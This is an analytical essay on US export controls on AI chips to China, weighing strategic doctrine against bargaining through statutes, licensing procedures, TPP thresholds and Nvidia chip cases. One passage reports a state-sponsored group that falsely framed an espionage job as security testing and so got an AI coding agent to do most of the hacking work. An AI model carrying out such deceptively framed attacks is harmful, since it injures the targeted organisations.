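# US Chip Export Controls on China: Strategic Doctrine or Case-by-Case Bargaining

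## How the United States controls chip exports, and how doctrine can be told from bargaining

American export controls on chips require companies to get the government's permission before sending certain semiconductors, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers abroad. Their main target has been China since October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese customers. American officials have since tightened, loosened, suspended and put a price on parts of those restrictions. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked one chip, then allowed it again about three months later.

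Observers explain this record in three ways. Some think the government follows a strategic doctrine and that the changes refine it. Others think it trades access to chips for things it wants from Beijing or from the companies that sell them. Still others think several agencies pursue different goals, and that current policy reflects whichever agency won most recently. All three are claims about how officials make decisions, so it helps to know the procedures they work with.

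### Why the chips matter, and why American law reaches Taiwan

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of fairly simple calculations, and chips that do many of them at once are the fastest at it. The leading seller of these chips is Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that only a few companies can manufacture them and that they depend on a specialized memory that is in short supply. Export controls could work because of this scarcity, since a government gains little by withholding something the buyer can easily get elsewhere.

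Armed forces have long wanted fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, and AI gives them more reasons to want them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group falsely presented the job to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive security testing, then used the agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty targets. The group penetrated a few of them. The campaign is good evidence that advanced AI matters in conflict between states, but weaker evidence for restricting chips, because the attackers used a commercial American model and needed no advanced chips of their own. The case for chip controls also depends on the premise that a country short of chips will train worse models or run fewer copies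 of them.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies mainly on TSMC, a contract manufacturer (a "foundry") in Taiwan, to make them. A finished chip could therefore travel from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. Congress accounted for this possibility in the export control statute, part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), which directs the President to control exports of items under American jurisdiction "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons".

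The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Advanced foundries depend on American design software and machines, so in practice the rule can cover nearly everything they make. If a Chinese company on a US restricted list sends a chip design to a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry needs a licence from Washington before it may deliver, even though neither party is American and nothing crosses an American border. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes this arrangement for thirteen Chinese organisations that the government listed in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more rules of the same type, including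 for chipmaking equipment.

A foundry may not know what a chip is for, so under a January 2025 rule the government presumes that certain advanced chips leaving a foundry or packaging company are controlled AI chips. The presumption no longer applies if an approved designer or packager vouches for the chip, or if the designer meets set criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later pushed back a deadline in the rule.

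### From the statute to the licence

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. Under its opening list of purposes, officials are to use controls only after "full consideration" of the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary to further foreign policy significantly or to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. They are also to preserve the country's military superiority and its leadership in science and technology. Congress added that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. It also warned that controls tend to be less effective when one country alone imposes them on widely available goods, a problem known in the field as foreign availability.

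These purposes can conflict. An official who wants to keep a chip out of China can cite its military potential, and one who wants to sell it can cite competitiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the balance between security and exports as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive for decades. The Act makes it harder to favour one purpose, since officials may use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives". Citing the statute therefore proves very little about which policy an official is following. The list of purposes includes neither revenue nor trade concessions, but it does include "foreign policy", a term broad enough that a president could argue it covers a truce with Beijing.

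The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It can issue rules very quickly because the Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. It often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. One example is the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and comments were due by 15 May, the day companies generally had to start complying.

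The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can aim a control at a product, a buyer or a single seller. Product controls set a performance limit, above which exporters need a licence for certain destinations. The rule of 7 October 2022 controlled advanced chips and supercomputers this way, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it a year later. Since November 2023 the requirement has depended on the company as well as the destination, so exporters also need a licence to sell these products to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. This became uncertain in May 2025. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced then that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Guidance from BIS (2026) resolved the doubt a year later, and CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*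 (2026) explains that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed.

Chinese developers could still rent chips to train their models, since a data centre in Malaysia can sell them computing time over the internet. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions, according to its statement in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, says the rule covers exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because Commerce Secretary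 Howard Lutnick judged the risk of diversion there to be unusually high.

Controls on a buyer work through the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. A committee of officials from several departments votes on additions and on listed companies' requests to be removed, and an agency that disagrees can take the question higher, under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. Listed companies could buy through unlisted subsidiaries until 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the controls to any foreign firm that listed companies own by half or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Lawyers call this the affiliates rule. Six weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls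 for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule, and BIS has since prolonged the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

The quickest instrument is the is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a given product or customer. BIS publishes no rule, and outsiders usually learn of the letter only if the company discloses it, as Nvidia did in August 2022, weeks before the first public chip rule. An order to one firm can have wide effects. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it switched the models off for everybody.

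Once a control is in place, the decisions that matter are about licences. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, though each may tell BIS that it does not need to see certain kinds. The timetable is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*. BIS has nine days to refer an application, and the other departments have thirty to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the case goes up a ladder:

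1. The chair of the Operating Committee, a BIS official, hears the agencies and decides within 14 days. An agency that disagrees has five days to appeal.
2. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote within 11 days. Only an official who holds, or is acting in, a Senate-confirmed post may bring the appeal. Dissenters again have five days.
3. The Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce, votes within another 11 days. This time the head of the agency must sign the appeal.
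4. Any agency still unhappy has five days to take the matter to the President.

The intervals add up to ninety days, which is also the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. Cases can take longer because the clock stops while BIS checks on a buyer, waits for assurances from a foreign government or negotiates changes with the applicant. Commerce decides first, but the other departments can outvote it at higher levels of review. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explains that a company learns the decision on its application but not what each agency objected to.

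The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a review policy for each type of export, and two of these policies recur in the chip rules. Under a presumption of denial, agencies refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Much of the effect of a presumption of denial comes from discouraging companies from applying, so BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

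### The chips and the main decisions

Five Nvidia names come up again and again in the dispute:

- The A100, from 2020, was the standard chip for training large AI models when the controls began.
- The H100, from 2022, is its much faster successor.
- The H20 is a slower relative of the H100 that Nvidia built to stay within the American limits for China, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).
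- The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and is far more powerful than the H20.
- Blackwell is the generation after the H200, and was Nvidia's most advanced in October 2025.

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act becomes law | U.S. Code |
| May 2019 | BIS puts the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List | BIS notice |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries abroad make to Huawei's designs | BIS notice |
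| December 2020 | BIS lists SMIC, China's largest foundry | BIS notice |
| August 2022 | A letter to Nvidia requires licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China | Nvidia securities filing |
| October 2022 | BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the chip limits and extends them to Chinese-owned firms abroad | Bureau of Industry and Security; CM Trade Law |
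| December 2024 | BIS adds foreign direct product rules and equipment controls | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI diffusion rule | Hogan Lovells |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China | Becher |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | NTD |
| July 2025 | The administration tells Nvidia it may resume H20 sales | Becher |
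| August 2025 | Trump confirms that Nvidia will pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China | Trump's news conference |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the affiliates rule | Cleary Trade Watch |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of proceeds going to the United States | ABC News |
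| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms abroad need licences | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Autumn 2026 | BIS prolongs the suspension of the affiliates rule | PolicyRisk |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts exports to data centres that rent computing to Chinese firms | Johnson |

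### Telling doctrine from bargaining

A doctrine is a stated aim with a rule for reaching it, which officials apply the same way regardless of who asks or what else they are negotiating. Bargaining means setting or lifting a control in return for something else, such as minerals, money, purchases or political support. Officials rarely say which they are doing, so outsiders have to infer it from signs. Four signs seem useful, though some are more reliable than others.

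If a doctrine sets the limits, someone who knows its aim should be able to derive them, at least roughly. A technical-looking number in a regulation is not enough to show that a doctrine exists. The January 2026 rule applies to chips below 21,000 on the government's measure of processing speed and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American technological superiority, but the rule's preamble gives no calculation that leads from that aim to 21,000, and Trump had announced sales of the H200, by name, the month before. Officials may have started from a tolerable level of risk and found that the H200 fell below it, or they may equally have started from the H200 and drawn the line above it.

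Another sign is whether controls change when negotiations do. BIS suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks, following a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, which fits bargaining well. The November 2026 rule is harder to classify. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, points out that it came just before another Trump–Xi meeting. Officials could have tightened controls then to gain leverage, or they could have been ignoring the diplomatic calendar. The rule also came during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over the suspected diversion of chips to China, and that alone might explain the date. Timing is persuasive evidence only when a document or an official connects the change in controls to the negotiations.

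When the United States gets something in return for loosening a control, the decision is harder to explain as doctrine. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as one side of an exchange, and the 25 percent share of H200 proceeds is clearly a payment. But every licence has conditions, so the question is whether a given condition makes the export safer. A laboratory test that confirms a chip's speed reduces the risk that the control exists to address, while a share of the revenue leaves the chip exactly as powerful as before.

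Finally, a doctrine should treat like cases alike. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. There may be a good reason for the difference, but BIS gave none in the preamble. Consistency is very hard to check in individual licensing decisions, because the process is closed and outsiders cannot compare applications. Uneven treatment also does not necessarily indicate bargaining. If the government received nothing in return, the likelier explanation is that agencies disagreed and different ones prevailed in different cases.

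In the regulations, "case-by-case review" only describes how reviewers approach an application. It does not mean, as it would in ordinary speech, that officials make up the policy as they go. BIS already used it, for instance, for certain items where a foreign product outside the controls does the same job, which is a principled exception for foreign availability. Reviewers who apply one standard to every application are following a doctrine even if they approve some and refuse others. A presumption of denial can also be a bargaining chip if officials adopt it in order to give it up later.

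A doctrine can also include bargaining. The Export Control Reform Act tells the government to take "all the necessary steps" to get other countries to adopt matching controls, and that usually involves offering them something. A government might also decide on security grounds that China may have chips up to some level, and then charge whatever it can for them. That policy would involve payments and shifts during talks, but it would still be a doctrine as long as the level itself was not negotiable. The useful evidence is therefore what officials refuse to trade when the other side wants it. ABC News reported that Trump said after his October 2025 meeting with Xi that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell. Blackwell may have been above a fixed limit, or Trump may have been keeping it for a later round of talks.

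## The view that controls follow a doctrine of keeping the largest possible lead

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that American export controls should aim for a larger lead over competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*, Sullivan (2022) said the old "sliding scale" approach, which required staying only a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the strategic environment. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, which process and store a computer's data, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

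Three weeks later BIS issued its first broad controls on chips for China. People who think chip policy follows a doctrine start from this sequence, in which a senior official states an aim and the agency then writes rules that serve it. The government had already told Nvidia in August that it needed licences to sell its best chips to China. That doesn't fit this order neatly, but it is consistent with a doctrine, since a policy can exist before an official describes it in a speech.

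The practical difference between the two aims grows over time. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. If a government always stays two generations ahead, the buyer's chips are always a quarter as fast as the best. If it instead fixes a ceiling at today's best chip, the buyer has equal speed at first, half after two years, a quarter after four and an eighth after six. Sullivan's phrase points to the second policy, a denial doctrine, which holds China's access to chips at a fixed ceiling while American chips keep improving.

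### Sullivan's case, and its limits

Sullivan argued that a few technologies matter far more than the rest, and guessed that eighty percent of the country's success would depend on twenty percent of them. Computing was one of his three families of technology, along with biotechnology and clean energy, because advances in computing speed up nearly every science and drive military modernisation. He described a competitor determined to overtake the United States that would spend almost without limit to do it. A two-generation lead looks less safe against such a rival than against one content to follow.

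Sullivan cited the example of Russia, saying that restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. This goes further than keeping a lead. A government that uses controls to harm an adversary could also offer to lift them in return for concessions, though Sullivan did not suggest this.

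Sullivan (2023) set out the limits of the policy the following April in a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. He said the government was protecting its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence". Controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance", and they were not the "technology blockade" that Beijing alleged. He noted that trade between the two countries had reached a record the year before.

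The two speeches are compatible, though they can sound contradictory, because a government can seek a very large lead in very few technologies. The yard is the set of technologies that the government controls, and the fence is how strictly it controls them. Together the speeches contain most of a doctrine: an aim (the largest possible lead) and a rule for where to apply it (technology that could tilt the military balance). Neither speech sets the speed at which a chip becomes important enough to control, so BIS had to decide that.

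### Chips, factories and engineers

The October 2022 rule restricted China's access to advanced chips, the foreign machines it needs to make them, and the people who know how to run those machines. These restrictions depend on one another, because if China cannot buy advanced chips, it will try to make them.

For the chips themselves, the Bureau of Industry and Security told reviewers to presume denial for most applications. It expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. For factories, the agency required a licence to supply any item under American jurisdiction to a Chinese plant that makes chips above a certain level. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the levels:

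- logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors, at the manufacturing generations called 16 or 14 nanometres, or finer
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, a measure of how closely its features are packed
- flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more

The rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping such factories, even if the machine they were servicing was foreign and otherwise outside American control. The law lets the government restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, but until then the restrictions had mostly applied only when people knew what they were contributing to. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, made it too hard for anyone to know, so it required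 a licence even from people who could not determine the end use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put all this into force within two weeks. Companies complained, and a year later BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire key manufacturing machines. An agency trying to preserve the largest possible lead would reason this way. The reasoning makes less sense for an agency that wanted to use the controls as a bargaining threat, since a delay would give China time to make an offer.

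### The arithmetic of the chip limits

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it met two criteria. The first was speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, with a threshold of 4,800. Without the multiplication by bit length, many AI chips would score twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so a chip's score would depend on which figure the company chose to report.

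The second test was how quickly the chip could exchange data with other chips, and the limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections between chips can leave fast processors idle.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either speed, in trillions, by the number of bits gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the speed limit. (The sheet also lists figures twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule ignores those.) The A100's links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for the second test, so it met that test too.

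The 2022 rule did not cover a chip that failed either test. This allowed Nvidia to offer Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor speed as the A100 but slower links, usually reported as 400 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test on links. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, which fits the A800. It also gave the speed measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a precise formula:

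TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. For the A100, the result is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again. The limit stayed at 4,800, but the rule no longer tested the links between chips, so the A800 now exceeded it.

BIS also anticipated that a buyer who couldn't get one large chip might buy several small ones with the same total computing power. So it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the score by padding the chip with older silicon.

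According to Nvidia, the A100's die, the piece of silicon, measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. If it were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below 4,800, and would have escaped the 2022 rule. But each half would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.04. The 2023 rule applies the strictest controls to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and the half-chip meets both conditions. Quarters would escape, at 1,248 each, so the rule does not stop someone willing to connect a very large number of very small chips.

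Below this came a second tier, for chips that could still train large models if the buyer had enough resources. A data-centre chip falls into it in either of two ways:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Companies could ship these to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale with other agencies and could refuse it.

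These thresholds allow a large, slow chip. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip avoids the second tier only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of the A100. Just under 2,400, the density only has to be below 3.2, and a chip the size of the A100 would have a density of about 2.9. So anyone designing the fastest large chip that could go to China without notice would aim slightly below 2,400.

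The H20 seems to fall just under the threshold. Its commonly cited speed is 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If that figure is right, its TPP is 2,368, 32 points below the threshold of 2,400.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Free, because of slower links | Controlled |
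| Half an A100 (imaginary) | 2,496 | 6.04 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 (commonly cited figures) | 2,368 | about 2.9 | Free | Free |

### Closing gaps, or drawing lines around products

The limits closely follow the A100's specifications. The speed limit is 4 percent below the chip's speed, the 2022 limit on links equals its link speed, and the top density limit is 2 percent below its density. The August 2022 letter to Nvidia had also named the A100. Officials very likely started with that chip and set the limits at or just below its specifications, much as they may have started with the H200 in January 2026 and set the limits above it.

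Setting the ceiling at the level of 2020's standard training chip is only weak evidence against a denial doctrine, because a fixed ceiling has to be somewhere and that was a reasonable place for it. A ceiling that rose as Nvidia released better products would count more heavily against the doctrine, but the ceiling didn't rise under Biden. BIS kept the threshold at 4,800 in 2023, although the much faster H100 was by then on the market. When Nvidia designed a chip to fit the rule, BIS changed the rule to cover it and explained the change by what the chip could do. BIS published the revision a month before Biden met Xi Jinping in California and let it take effect on schedule. The 2023 revision is therefore good evidence that BIS was closing gaps in the controls.

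The H20 is harder to explain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have predicted a chip like it from its own numbers, and Biden's officials left it on sale until the end of their term. The Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. The 2,400 threshold was too high for a policy aimed at the largest possible lead. The 2023 rule suggests why BIS did not set it lower. BIS wrote that it wanted a "calibrated approach" that would not undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade, and it exempted slower chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres. The aim was something like the largest lead available at a tolerable cost to American companies. This can still be a doctrine, but a looser one than Sullivan's phrase, because officials have to judge what cost is tolerable and companies will argue with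 them.

### Machines and memory

By December 2024 BIS was paying more attention to what China could make for itself. Its new rule added chipmaking machines to the control list, including some made abroad with American technology. It also specified that a software key is subject to the same controls as the product it unlocks, so an exporter cannot treat the key to controlled chip-design software as an ordinary file.

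The rule's other main target was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor very quickly. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, so a processor can have a high TPP and still spend much of its time waiting for data. A Chinese company that designs its own AI processor needs fast memory to use the processor's full computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security described high-bandwidth memory as necessary for advanced AI models and supercomputing.

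BIS restricted finished chips, then the most obvious substitutes, then the parts for a Chinese-made version. Each step fits a doctrine of keeping the largest possible lead. The controls were inconsistent, though, because the H20 came with high-bandwidth memory attached and stayed on sale for four months after BIS restricted that memory as a component.

### The diffusion rule and its end

None of these limits stopped Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries. In 2023 a commenter warned that they could rent computing power from foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

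The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the Biden administration's broadest attempt to deal with this. It controlled how much computing power could go to each part of the world, and sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced caps on the total they could import, counted in TPP, although data-centre operators could get larger amounts by meeting security conditions.
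- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out.

The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it.

The AI Diffusion Rule applied the doctrine of denial thoroughly. A country's AI capacity depends on how much computing it can use, wherever the machines are, so a government that wants the largest possible lead has to consider data centres in third countries. But the rule placed heavy demands on governments that had done nothing wrong. When the Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, the department said that it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries in the middle tier.

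One defense of the view that the United States has a lasting doctrine is that the new administration dropped the method but kept the aim, since China remained under the earlier limits. The November 2026 rule on remote access supports this defense, because a different administration had returned to the same gap. But by then the gap had stayed open for at least three years after BIS acknowledged it. The evidence for a doctrine is much stronger for the Biden administration between 2022 and January 2025 than for the United States as a whole since then.

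### Objections

Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, thought the policy in Sullivan's 2023 speech did too little and would have preferred much broader restrictions. He wrote in a collection of responses published by Brookings that reducing dependence on China was not enough and that the two economies needed to separate.

A more common complaint is that the "small yard" of controlled technology kept growing. In 2022 the chip limits applied to exports to China. A year later they applied to dozens of countries, and the diffusion rule would have extended them to the world. The list of controlled items, which began with chips and chipmaking machines, grew to include memory and model weights. Sullivan had said in 2023 that the measures concerned "a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries" and did not target emerging economies.

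Defenders can reply that the controls still targeted the same technologies and that the later rules closed gaps in them. This is convincing for the 2023 revision. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It told reviewers to presume approval for the newly covered countries outside the arms embargo list, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another embargoed country. The reply is less convincing for the diffusion rule, because import caps on friendly countries would have seriously restricted their own industries, whatever the rule did about China.

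The aim itself may also contribute to this growth. A lead "as large as possible" has no defined stopping point, because officials can always find another component to restrict or another route to block. Sullivan seems to have seen a need for something more definite. After leaving office, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that to prevail over China in technology, Washington needed "a clear definition of success" and a consistent strategy for reaching it.

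Critics also say that the purpose of the controls slid from military uses to AI in general. Officials described that purpose differently from the start. When the 2022 rule came out, Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services, according to BIS. That aim concerned particular users, whereas Sullivan's concerned one country's lead over another. The rules moved towards Sullivan's version. In 2022 BIS focused on nuclear weapons, missile design and surveillance, although it also mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2023 it put more weight on frontier AI models. By December 2024 it was treating China's wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a threat in itself, because the industry would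 supply China's armed forces.

Supporters reply that nobody can separate military from civilian uses. A chip that trains a model to recommend products can also train one to recognise targets, and under China's policy of military-civil fusion, a civilian buyer offers little assurance. This is a good argument for controlling chips broadly, but it undermines the promise of a small yard. If any strong AI system might shift the military balance, Sullivan's test no longer excludes much, and the doctrine becomes one of holding back Chinese AI altogether. Its supporters may be willing to accept that, but they should then defend it as such, including the harm to Chinese hospitals and businesses that pose no threat.

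The most serious objection to the doctrine is that controls push China to build its own industry, which could shorten the lead they are meant to preserve. Companies and their representatives raised versions of this objection early on. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the 2022 rule kept out. Another commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that foreign manufacturers would design American technology out of their products to escape its jurisdiction. BIS acknowledged that controls imposed by one country alone could put American companies at a disadvantage and said it would watch for such redesigns, but it refused to narrow the rules that reach foreign-made goods.

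In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Chinese leaders had sought a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, so the controls cannot have created that ambition. It also wrote that China had responded to the controls by supporting research, building alternative factories and funding its own makers of chip equipment. The controls therefore seem to have made China work harder toward a goal it already had.

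But trying harder will not necessarily help China succeed sooner. The controls shorten the American lead by cutting off foreign competitors, which guarantees customers for Chinese toolmakers, and lengthen it by denying Chinese chip factories some of the best machines in the world. The net effect depends largely on how long China needs to build those machines itself. When BIS restricted more of them in 2024, it was betting that this would take a long time.

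## The view that selling older chips to keep China dependent is also a doctrine

When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a reason quite unlike Sullivan's. According to *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, he wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and software used to build AI. Rhodium calls this approach a "sliding scale", also Sullivan's name for the policy he was abandoning.

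Under the dependence doctrine, the United States sells China chips less advanced than its best so that Chinese developers keep relying on American technology. The doctrine's supporters want American leadership in AI as much as Sullivan did, but they disagree with him about what sustains it. Lutnick also suggested that the H20 decision was a concession in exchange for rare-earth magnets, so his motives were probably mixed, but the argument could still guide policy.

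### The case for selling

Supporters think a fixed limit protects Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. If American law stops Nvidia from selling China chips above a certain speed, Huawei only has to pass that speed to have the best chip a Chinese company can legally buy, even if Nvidia's newest is ten times faster. Huawei then spends the revenue from that very large market on better chips and eventually competes abroad.

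Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia profits if officials believe this, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar argument. Rhodium Group notes that he also favoured physical audits of where exported chips end up. Audits matter to this doctrine because it fails if the best chips reach China too.

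The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that exports take revenue from Chinese competitors and fund American research into the next generation of chips. Older chips suit this purpose well because Nvidia has already paid to design them.

The argument about software may be the most important. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's platform, which has a huge collection of libraries and tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, and switching between the two causes serious delays. On this view, a ban does lasting damage because it forces Chinese developers to switch to Huawei, and they may then have little reason to go through those delays again to return, even if the ban ends.

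### How high the ceiling should be

Supporters often cite foreign availability, a concern Congress wrote into the Export Control Reform Act. The Biden administration gave this argument little weight, but the Trump administration revived it.

But foreign availability and dependence justify different limits. Foreign availability is a good reason to let Nvidia export chips up to the level Huawei already sells, because those exports add little to what China can do. To keep customers whose government would rather they bought Chinese, Nvidia has to offer something clearly better than Huawei's best. Under the dependence doctrine, the US accepts the resulting gain in what China can do in return for holding the market.

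To keep China dependent, Washington has to raise the permitted level as Chinese chips improve, so the faster China's industry improves, the better the American chips it can buy. Suppose the best American chip has a speed of 100, the best Chinese chip has a speed of 30, and Washington permits exports up to 50. If both industries double their speeds in two years, the best Chinese chip reaches 60 and Chinese customers no longer want an American chip at 50. Washington would have to permit about 100 to keep them, whereas under a denial doctrine the limit would stay at 50. If the best Chinese chip instead reached 150, Washington would have to permit more than 150, close to the best American speed of 200.

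This doctrine also gives officials a lot of freedom. At the start of the example, they could defend any limit between 30 and 100 as a way to keep China dependent. An official who was really trading chips for minerals could defend the result the same way.

The number of chips Huawei can make matters as well as their speed. A Huawei chip that equals Nvidia's on paper is little use to a company that must wait a year for it. According to Rhodium Group, one of the most prominent objections to the 2025 decision is that officials treated Huawei's chips as a substitute, although Huawei could not make nearly enough of them.

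### What the January 2026 rule allows

The H200 decision was a much larger step than the return of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fall below the January 2026 limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second, but it doesn't give their scores.

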